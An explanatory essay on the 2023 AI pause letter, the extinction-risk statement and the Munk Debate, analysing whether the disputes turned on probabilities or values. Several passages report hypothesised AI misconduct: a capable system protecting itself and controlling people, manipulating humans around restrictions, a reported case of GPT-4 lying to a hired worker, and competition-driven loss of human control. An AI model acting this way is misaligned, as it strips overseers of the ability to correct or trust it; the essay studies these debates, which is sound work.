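# Probabilities or values: what the 2023 disputes over the AI pause letter and the extinction-risk statement turned on

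## The letter, the statement and the debates of 2023

Between March and June 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners argued in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and what to do about it. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger language model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Both surprised many people who had spent their careers in the field. Two short documents then set the terms of the argument. One was an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training projects, and the other was a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent scientists signed one or both, others attacked them, and several of those involved met on stage or on air. It is easier to establish who said what than whether they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, or about what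 matters and how much risk is acceptable.

### Basic terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Rudyard Griffiths, the Canadian host of one of the 2023 debates, defined it similarly in interviews published by The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, as either the end of civilisation or a setback from which it can never regain its course. The second half of the definition covers a future in which people survive but machines permanently run their affairs, so the term is broader than "extinction".

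*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The figure means little unless the person specifies the outcome and the time span. A ten per cent chance of extinction by 2030 is a very different forecast from a ten per cent chance of any permanent loss of control at any time.

*Human-level AI* means a system that matches people at almost all intellectual work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the open letter, described AGI in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task. *Superintelligence* means a system much more capable than any person.

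*Alignment* is the problem of getting a machine to act as its makers intend. On the American news programme Democracy Now! (*Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*), Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, compared machines with companies. Society wants useful goods and services from companies but cannot dictate that directly, so it lets them maximise profit within the law, and some of them find loopholes or lobby to change the law. An AI system, he argued, might likewise follow its instructions literally without doing what was intended. He also told Griffiths that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that survives, so a capable machine might come to protect itself, and then to control its surroundings, including people, without anyone having asked it to.

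### The Letter

The first document, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the Letter), is dated 22 March 2023. The Institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook) and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the Institute asked them to sign.

The signatories of the pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data.) They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit,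 that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Institute replied in its FAQ that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power. It also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months.

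The Letter presents its dangers as four questions: whether people should let machines swamp the public with propaganda and falsehood, whether they should automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", whether they should build nonhuman minds that could one day outdo and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Existing systems could already do the first, while the last two concerned machines that nobody had built. The Letter gives no probability for any of these dangers, and the word "extinction" does not appear in its body. Instead of making a forecast, the signatories said that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

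Signature counts differ mostly because they date from different times. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* gave more than 2,000 a few days later. A copy that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May has 27,565. The Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) and Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) both give "more than 30,000", and the counter on the Letter's page has since reached 31,810. The earliest figures are the least reliable, because somebody shared the text on social media before the Institute's embargo ended and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

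The signatories of the pause letter included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Communications of the ACM noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet did not sign.

### The first critics

Objections came within hours from people who had little in common. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind systems such as GPT-4) who now runs Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He pointed to what AI was doing for education, health care and food, and he thought it was awful policy for governments to halt technologies they did not understand.

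The Letter's first footnote cited work by a second group of critics, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) discusses the harms of ever larger language models, and its title refers to programs that produce fluent text from statistical patterns without understanding it. In a joint reply on 31 March, they agreed with several of the Letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said that by treating questionable ideas as given, the Letter "asserts a set of priorities" that suits the Institute's supporters. The Institute replied in its FAQ of the same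 day that it was also worried about discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour, and that working on one set of problems did not exclude working on the other.

### Hinton on CNN

Geoffrey Hinton's position shows that, from the start, people could fear catastrophe from AI without supporting the pause. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. At the start of May he left Google after a decade there so that he could speak freely. On 2 May he told Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) that a machine much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them and would find ways around their restrictions. He said he had not signed the Letter because the Chinese would keep working if Americans stopped, and nobody could easily check. He also told Reuters, in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried on 8 May, that a pause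 was "utterly unrealistic", though he counted himself among those who regard AI as an existential risk.

Tapper then asked whether Hinton wished he had stood up for earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020. Hinton answered that their concerns differed from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

The remark caused offence. In a coalition letter that the advocacy group Free Press posted the following week, the signers rejected the premise that only wealthy white men get to decide. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that the people who had spoken up earliest, and with the most concrete concerns, were generally women, particularly Black women and women of colour. Margaret Mitchell was already upset with Hinton for another reason. In a report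 that Fortune (2023) ran on 3 May, she complained that he had kept quiet while he held a position of power at Google.

### The Statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published the second document, the *Statement on AI Risk* (hereafter the Statement). Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

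The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks while so many other AI risks were under discussion, and a short text might help. The Center also wanted to create *common knowledge*: each expert who took extinction seriously should know that many others did too, and that those others also knew this. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) listed what the statement left out: what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who would be responsible for doing so.

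Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the cryptographer Martin Hellman appeared further down. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed, and LeCun did not sign. Bengio and Russell had signed the Letter too, but a text that proposed no particular policy could also attract people who had not, most obviously Hinton and Altman.

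Two days later Democracy Now! brought together Bengio, Max Tegmark and Tawana Petty. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute. Petty was policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory uses of AI. She told them that women had been warning for years about false arrests, police surveillance and biased medical software, and that the recent letters instead discussed "futuristic possible risks". Tegmark said he strongly supported everything she had said about those harms but refused to choose between the two concerns, arguing that nobody stops work on cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. Bengio took her words as an accusation and called it false, citing his own work on AI ethics since 2016.

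Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, described the existential warning as one of at least three extremes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took another in his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he dismissed the fear that AI would kill everyone and urged companies to build it as fast as they could.

### The Munk Debate

The best-known confrontation took place on the evening of 22 June 2023, before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, set the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", as its *Munk Dialogue on AI* records. Tegmark and Bengio argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies complex systems, argued against. (She is no relation of the argument over the Letter's footnote;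 that was Margaret Mitchell.)

According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the audience voted before and after the speeches, and the side against the motion won because it gained ground between the two votes. Griffiths had interviewed each speaker beforehand and asked all four which argument from the other side they found most credible. LeCun told him that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, while Melanie Mitchell said that current systems had no desires or agency of their own. Tegmark spoke of a race between the power of the technology and the wisdom to manage it, and Bengio spoke of people with malicious or mistaken aims getting hold of machines smarter than themselves.

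The resolution contains no number or date. A listener who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could have voted for it because they found that threat to everyone alive intolerable, or against it because they thought catastrophe would almost certainly not happen.

### Two sentences with two readings

The same difficulty affects the central texts. The Statement's sentence is about what should be a priority, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it in good faith because so much would be lost if it happened. But the sentence can also be read as a claim about likelihood, which puts extinction from AI in the same class as dangers that everyone accepts are real. The Center encouraged that reading in its press release headline, which placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

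On the other side, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, sums up the four researchers' reply by calling the harms of AI "real and present". "Real" suggests a contrast with imaginary dangers, and so a belief about what will happen. "Present" suggests a contrast with future dangers, and so a view about whom to help first, whatever the odds of a later catastrophe. The question is which reading fits what the two sides believed and wanted, and whether it fits everyone on a side.

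## What it means for a dispute to turn on probabilities or on values

Two people who argue about a pause may believe different things about what AI will do, want different things, or both. The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson named the first two cases in an essay first published in 1948 and included in his *Facts and Values* (1963). *Disagreement in belief* occurs when two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to let the other's stand, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. *Disagreement in attitude* occurs when one person favours something that another opposes or favours less, so that they cannot both be satisfied, and neither is content to let the other's attitude stand. Stevenson's example is two men who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants.

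According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson accepted that people often differ without bothering to argue, because they expect no clash or have no time for one. The two diners can eat apart. But neither side in the 2023 AI disputes could let the other go its own way, because a moratorium on large training projects would bind the people who think it pointless, and an extinction would kill those who had thought it impossible.

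The subject of an argument does not show which kind of disagreement it is. Two people who dispute whether most voters will favour a new tax are arguing about attitudes, but they disagree in belief, and a poll could settle it. A dispute over how many AI researchers fear extinction is likewise about facts, although it concerns fears.

Most serious disputes involve disagreement about both facts and values. Stevenson described a union that wants higher wages and a company that does not. The two sides may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. He thought that their disagreement in attitude, over what wages should be, determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. The company gains nothing by pointing out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, since this is unlikely to change what anybody wants now.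 If the company agrees to pay more, the union will stop arguing about living costs even if nobody has settled that question, but the dispute will continue if both sides agree on every fact and still want different wages.

Attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child no longer wants to touch a live coal once they believe it will burn them. But Stevenson thought two people could share every belief, make no mistake in their reasoning, and still disagree about what to do because their temperament, upbringing or social position made them want different things. In an example from his book *Ethics and Language* (1944), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

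Stevenson built a controversial theory of ethics on this distinction. He held that moral judgements do not simply describe anything and that people use them largely to express and change attitudes. The distinction can be used without the theory. Someone who believes in moral facts can treat a disagreement in attitude as a disagreement about those facts, which information about computers would not resolve by itself. In *Disagreement without belief*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2021) propose instead that people disagree only if they share a project whose standards give at least one of them reason to change. On that view, a campaigner against biased policing software and a researcher who works on preventing extinction might not disagree at all until they need the same money, laws or public attention.

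### How large a risk is, and whether to accept it

John and his mother agree about the *magnitude* of a risk, which is how likely the harm is and how large it would be. They disagree about its *acceptability*, which is whether it is worth taking, given the benefits, who bears the risk and who agreed to it.

The word "risk" makes disputes about probabilities easy to confuse with disputes about values. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists five technical uses of the word. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can mean the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. A "decision under risk" is one made with known probabilities. Professional risk analysts usually mean the product of probability and badness, so they can give a high figure to a danger that other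 people would call remote. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone is a small risk if "risk" means probability. If it means the product, and badness is measured in deaths among the eight billion people now alive, the same danger amounts to eight million expected deaths. Two people who agree about both the odds and the outcome could therefore still disagree over whether the risk is "small".

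Neither figure shows whether anyone should run the risk. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued against the idea of a *de minimis* risk, one so small that regulators may ignore it whatever its source. In his view, people should judge a risk together with the benefits of the technology that creates it, and should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed. A tiny risk from a useless product may be unacceptable, while people may accept a much larger one from a medicine they need.

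An earlier book, also called *Acceptable Risk*, by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984) compares three ways of deciding how safe is safe enough: relying on the judgement of professionals, "bootstrapping" (using the risks a society has tolerated in the past as a guide to what it should tolerate now), and formally analysing costs and benefits. People who agree about a danger can therefore disagree about how to judge whether it is acceptable, and so about who gets to decide.

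### The threshold for a pause

Formal analysis shows exactly how a probability and a set of values combine into a policy. The simplest version comes from weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* considers someone who must decide whether to protect against bad weather, for instance by gritting a road before a possible frost. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms. Without protection, ice causes a loss L. If the probability of ice is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so protection is cheaper whenever q is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the case in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above ten per cent.

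The ratio differs between users. Richardson cites studies that put it at about 0.125 for winter road gritting and 0.03 for raisin drying. If the same forecaster gave each user a ten per cent chance of the weather they feared, the raisin grower should act and the road authority should not, even if both trusted the forecaster completely.

The road model assumes that protection works completely, and nobody claimed that for a six-month pause. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if there is no pause, and let r be the fraction of that danger that a pause would remove. Without the pause, the expected loss is pL. With it, the probability falls to (1 − r)p, so the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, and the cost C comes on top. The pause is the better choice when

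C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*. A person who weighs expected losses favours the pause if their own probability of catastrophe is above this threshold and opposes the pause if it is below.

Doctors use a formula of the same form, which lets us measure how far values alone can move a threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, applied it to patients who have had a blood clot and are deciding whether to keep taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. In the trial they used, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on a placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, so the drug removed about 81% of the risk of another clot. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. A patient who thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot should take the drug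 if the chance of another clot is above 5.9%. Most patients regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. If the chance of another clot is 4%, a patient who thinks the two equally bad should refuse the drug and one who would accept 22 bleeds should take it, and neither is making a medical error because they differ only in their values.

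### The missing question: whether a pause works

Both p and r in the formula are beliefs, not values. The size of r depends on whether rival laboratories would stop, whether anybody could check, and whether researchers would learn anything useful about safety in the meantime. Geoffrey Hinton, who feared a catastrophe but thought a pause unworkable, had a high p and a low r. If a pause let less careful developers catch up, r could be negative, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify the pause.

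Asking whether the two sides disagreed about probabilities or values is therefore incomplete, because they may have agreed on both and disagreed about what a pause would achieve. C and L also combine facts and values. How long a pause would delay a new medicine is a factual question, but how to weigh the patients waiting for it against a small change in the odds of extinction is a question of value. Similarly, how many people could live in the future is a factual question, but whether their absence would count as a loss is a question of value. Isolating the effect of values requires holding the factual parts fixed.

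### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up and were not proposed by anyone in the 2023 debates. Suppose that p is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and that everyone agrees a pause would remove a fraction r = 1% of that risk. Let L be 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive. Let C, the total harm from delayed medicines, slower growth and everything else a pause would sacrifice, be as bad as the loss of 2 million lives. Then rL is 80 million, and the pause is worthwhile if p is above 2 million divided by 80 million, or 2.5%.

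Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction, p, at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. By the first person's estimate, a pause lowers p by a fifth of a percentage point, which saves 16 million expected lives and easily justifies the pause. By the second person's estimate, it saves only 80,000, which is too few to justify it. They disagree about the pause only because they disagree about p.

The two people's positions can also change if their probabilities stay the same but what they care about changes. If both count future generations and this multiplies L by 100, the threshold falls to 0.025% and both favour the pause. If L instead stays at 8 billion but both care so much more about the benefits of AI that C is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 25% and both oppose the pause.

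| Values that both people hold | Threshold | Person at 20% | Person at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is 8 billion lives, C is 2 million | 2.5% | Favours the pause (16 million lives saved) | Opposes it (80,000 saved) |
| L is 100 times larger | 0.025% | Favours it (1.6 billion saved) | Favours it (8 million saved) |
| C is 10 times larger | 25% | Opposes it (16 million saved, 20 million lost) | Opposes it (80,000 saved, 20 million lost) |

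One person's probability is 200 times the other's in every row, but they disagree about policy only in the first. Different probabilities lead to a conflict over policy when the threshold lies between them, and the threshold depends partly on values. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about policy because of their values. If two people both put the chance at 1%, but one counts only the living and the other also counts future generations, the first opposes the pause and the second favours it.

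Sometimes a dispute turns on neither probabilities nor values alone. A supporter of the pause might put the chance of extinction at 20% and favor a pause if that chance is above 2.5%, while an opponent puts the chance at 0.1% and has a threshold of 25%. If the opponent accepted the supporter's probability, they would still oppose the pause, because 20% is below 25%. If they instead adopted the supporter's values, and with them the lower threshold, they would still oppose it, because 0.1% is below 2.5%. The opponent would have to change both to support the pause, whereas the supporter would change sides after adopting either the opponent's probability or their values. Someone who tried to win over the opponent with better evidence about extinction would fail, and might wrongly conclude that the evidence had never mattered.

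### Two tests

Real people rarely state their values for C and L, so one has to infer what motivates them from what they say and do. Stevenson's examples of the football player and the live coal suggest two ways to do this.

The *separation test* checks whether people who assign similar probabilities to catastrophe favour different policies, and whether people who assign different probabilities favour the same one. If they often do, something other than those probabilities is influencing their choices. The test is modelled on the case of John and his mother, who made the same estimate of the danger but reached opposite conclusions.

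This test can easily make a disagreement in belief look like a disagreement in values. In the invented example, lowering r from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold to 25%, the same effect as a tenfold increase in C. Someone who thinks a pause would be nearly useless will then behave like someone who places great value on the benefits of AI, and a survey that records only p(doom) and a policy can't be used to distinguish them. People who give similar figures may also be making different forecasts, if they have different outcomes or dates in mind.

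Shared support for a pause can also mislead. People who put the risk at 5% and at 50% may both favour a pause because both figures are above their thresholds for action. Or one of them may have signed the Letter out of concern about propaganda and job losses, which it also mentions. In Stevenson's chess example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker cannot tell from the move whether the expert thinks it strong or is being kind. A signature on an open letter likewise doesn't show which beliefs or aims led someone to sign.

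Probabilities and values are also hard to separate if they influence each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic medical model requires the two to be independent, so that the value of an outcome stays the same whatever its probability. If dread of extinction leads someone to think it more likely, or enthusiasm for AI leads someone to think it less likely, a difference in values will appear in a survey as a difference in estimated probability.

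To apply the *convergence test*, one finds people whose probability estimates changed because they met new evidence or spent time with opponents, then checks whether the policies they support changed too. If so, the case resembles the live coal, which suggests that the dispute turns on probabilities.

A threshold makes this test less decisive than it sounds. Someone who favours the pause at any risk above 2.5% should still favour it after lowering their estimate from 20% to 5%, even though they have lost most of their earlier fear. Their unchanged position does not show that they ignore evidence or that their real motive is something else. With the same threshold, someone who goes from 3% to 2% should change sides, though they have hardly changed their mind about AI. The test is not very informative unless we know roughly where a person's threshold is, and few people have worked out their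 own.

A belief and a position can also change together without the first causing the second. A researcher who leaves a company may feel free to voice an old fear and to back a policy the company disliked, and an observer would see both changes at once. Sometimes the position changes first and the belief follows, as when people come to support a cause and then find its factual claims more convincing. The policy may also change. If a second proposal for a pause included a reliable way to check compliance, a critic could support it with the same p and the same values because r had gone up.

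### People who do not weigh expected losses

Both the formula and the example assume that people compare expected losses. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the general form of this method, expected utility maximisation, as the standard utilitarian approach to risk. Many people are not utilitarians, and even some who work with the method criticise it.

Richardson names two limits of the weather model. It requires consequences that can be expressed as numbers, and it assumes a user who cares only about the average result over the long run. A road authority faces many winters, so its good and bad guesses even out, but extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run to average over. Replacing money or lives with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding, partly answers this objection. Someone who considers extinction worse than the deaths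 alone can use a larger L.

Someone might believe that no company may endanger everyone's life without their consent, however large the benefits. For that person C is irrelevant, and a fairly low probability may be enough to demand a halt. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites work on such rights by Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Nearly every activity, including driving, puts somebody else in a little danger, so a right against all risk would forbid almost everything. Most people who take this view must therefore accept some threshold of risk, but consent and fairness determine it, and making AI more beneficial would not raise it. An opponent of the pause may hold a similar principle, for instance that governments should not ban research because of harms that nobody has yet observed.

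Some people also decline to use probabilities. Hansson observes that outside textbook cases such as fair dice, hardly anyone knows the exact odds, and that human minds cannot keep every uncertainty open. People therefore treat many doubtful claims as settled for the time being, and he thinks "This will not happen" is sometimes a more useful attitude than a number. How much evidence one should demand before settling a claim this way depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be, a consideration known as *inductive risk*. A critic who dismisses extinction in this way has not assigned it a probability. If an analyst assigns 0.1% on the critic's behalf and multiplies it by eight billion, the result is an estimate of eight million expected deaths that the critic never accepted.

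Even people who don't object to expected-utility calculations often fail to follow them. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that patients and physicians frequently depart from expected utility, and that theories in which people try to avoid regret fit some of the evidence on doctors' decisions better. There is little reason to expect computer scientists and campaigners to be more consistent about an event that has never happened.

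The separation and convergence tests do not require anyone to use the formula, but these exceptions affect what the results mean. A person whose position stays the same while their probability estimate rises and falls may be defending a right that no probability could override, or may be weighing losses in the ordinary way with an estimate that never came near the threshold. Telling which requires looking at the reasons they gave.

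## What the debaters claimed about likelihood

The four speakers at the Munk Debate explained their reasons twice, first in interviews with Rudyard Griffiths that The Hub (2023) published and then on stage. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the whole recording, garbles names and often doesn't show who is speaking, so it is more reliable on which points came up than on who made them.

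Neither Max Tegmark nor Yoshua Bengio set out the case for the resolution formally, but it comes down to three premises:

1. Machines that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work may arrive within years or a few decades.
2. Such machines could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, by pursuing goals that nobody intended, by obeying someone who wants to do harm, or by outcompeting people.
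3. Society may not respond in time.

These premises are all about what may happen, so together they show only that a catastrophe is possible. Getting a probability requires estimating how likely each premise is, given the ones before it, and multiplying the estimates. An even chance for each gives one in eight, while a one-in-a-million chance for any of them limits the result to one in a million at most, however likely the other two are. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell could therefore both oppose the resolution while disagreeing with each other. Mitchell mainly denied that such machines were coming, and LeCun mainly denied that people would fail to control them.

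### When machines might surpass people

Bengio told Griffiths that recent systems had changed his mind about the danger, although he thought they came from more computing power and data, not from a scientific advance. He thought the systems still lacked what he called System 2, the slow deliberation people use to check a thought before voicing it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had only something like intuition, and gave answers that were usually good and sometimes completely wrong. But many researchers were working on the missing part, and he could not say whether they would need a few years or a few decades. He saw no barrier in principle, because the brain is a machine. He also said that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can.

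Bengio admitted that he should have thought earlier about how intelligence brings power, and had done so only in the previous few months. At the end of the debate, he said he would probably move his research towards safety and harmless applications such as health care, according to infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*. He has since founded Law Zero, which Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* describes as a non-profit for AI reliability and safety.

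Tegmark cited past forecasts as evidence. He said that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had wrongly thought machines were decades away from mastering language. He added that many people now expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one. Those two years ended in June 2025, when no machine could yet outperform people at everything.

A week before the debate, LeCun told reporters in Paris that there was "no question" machines would overtake people, though it would take many years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Accounts of his timeline differ. Bengio counted him among the experts who thought it could happen in a few years, and Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023), an analysis posted five days after the event, puts LeCun's estimate for human-level AI at five to twenty years.

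LeCun did not believe that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by enlarging existing large language models, which write by predicting one word after another. He bet that better designs would replace them within five years, by June 2028. At the end of 2026, language models were still at the centre of the strongest AI systems.

Mitchell rejected the premise, saying that nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years but that a machine able to threaten humanity was not foreseeable. People learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and much of what they learn is never written down. A language model learns passively from text, so she did not think it could acquire that knowledge. On stage the sceptics added that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also predicted superintelligent machines and been wrong.

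Mitchell thought news reports made current systems look more independent than they were. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She looked into the story and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed in every step, and that GPT-4 had no web access.

Byrnes, who works on AI safety and sided with the resolution, agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end but objected to her confidence. Thirty years earlier, deep learning had been a neglected field, and in 2023 researchers were also trying to give machines an understanding of cause and effect, or a built-in grasp of physics. He thought nobody should be 99% sure whether a given ability was more or less than thirty years away. He also disputed that thirty years was beyond the foreseeable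 future, since people plan for the climate of 2053 and save for retirements just as distant.

### Three routes to catastrophe

In his interview Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out.

The first is a "rogue" system that relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with ours. He said people have usually driven other species extinct this way, for instance by cutting down a rainforest for money and killing whatever lived there as a by-product.

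LeCun replied that machines would have no wish to dominate anyone. He said people have that drive because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans are intelligent but lack it. He added that even among people, the most intelligent are generally not the ones who want to lead. His reply addresses the fear that machines will want to dominate us, but not Tegmark's example, in which loggers killed animals they had no wish to dominate. Bengio's argument does not depend on such a wish either, because self-preservation is useful for almost any goal.

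Mitchell called it "a fallacy" to imagine a machine smarter than people in every respect that still lacked a common-sense understanding of them. She argued that a machine that intelligent, if asked to fix climate change, would know that people did not want it to kill everyone. Byrnes replied that "common sense" covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about norms, such as that it is bad to murder a friend for his belongings. He said that an intelligent sociopath knows the norm but does not care about it.

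This reply relies on what philosophers call the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Nobody used the term on stage, but readers argued about the thesis in the comments on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), a post by another supporter of the resolution. One commenter accepted the thesis but thought it very weak evidence of danger, because it shows only that an intelligent machine with terrible goals could exist. Another pointed out that engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random. Von Wendt answered that people don't know how to describe the world they want precisely enough to aim for it. So even if Mitchell was wrong about the fallacy, Tegmark needed a further argument to show that a rogue system was likely.

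Tegmark's second route is malicious use. If a mass shooter had an obedient superintelligence, he said, the shooter might tell it to kill as many people as possible. Bengio thought it almost certain that someone with malicious or confused aims would misuse such a system once it was widely available. LeCun's promise of subservient machines gives no protection here, because a subservient machine would also obey a murderer. LeCun replied that people have always faced armed villains, and that the good are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the stronger AI. Social networks already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

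Mitchell considered this the only plausible scenario but doubted that AI added much to it. Even without AI, a terrorist group could find out how to make weapons, and any attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology to threaten everyone.

The third route is competition. Companies that put AI in charge might beat those that keep human managers, and the same could happen to armies and then to governments. People would lose control and no longer be needed. When Griffiths put a similar scenario to Mitchell, she saw no evidence that AI would become capable enough to replace people in every part of their lives. The sceptics also argued on stage that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to decide for themselves. The other side replied that people could turn to mental work when machines took over physical work, but that superhuman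 AI would leave them nothing to turn to.

Tegmark also had critics outside the hall. According to Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, the commentators Scarfe and Foster argued that he gave no credible account of how extinction would happen and relied on speculation about future technology instead of present trends. He did name some steps on stage, such as an AI that designs bioweapons or improves itself. But each assumes a machine far more capable than any that existed in 2023, so anyone who shares Mitchell's doubts about timing will find them unconvincing.

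### LeCun's case that people will stay in control

LeCun gave the most detailed reasons for thinking that society would respond in time. He argued that engineers will have to build human-level AI deliberately and will get there gradually, rather than switching on a machine one day and finding it superintelligent. Early versions, he said, will be much less intelligent than people and will run in a closed test environment where their makers can turn them off. On stage he described starting with a machine about as clever as a mouse, making sure it behaved, and only then building something cleverer.

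He said there was no method yet for making human-level AI safe because there was no design for it. He compared asking in 2023 how to make such AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Turbojets later became extremely reliable because engineers put enormous effort into them, and he expected equally hard work on AI. He also thought the incentives were right, because people will not want dangerous machines, so only someone with bad intentions has a reason to build them.

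LeCun proposed a design he called "objective-driven" AI. Its makers would give the system objectives and safety constraints, and could also build in something like empathy. He told Griffiths that nobody had built it and that he did not know whether it would work. He also said that existing chatbots were "intrinsically unsafe" if one believed that enlarging them would produce human-level intelligence, which he did not believe.

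He said that if engineers could not make the technology safe, "we're just not going to build it". As precedents, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s. They had great promise, but governments and companies gave them up because of radiation and the spread of nuclear material.

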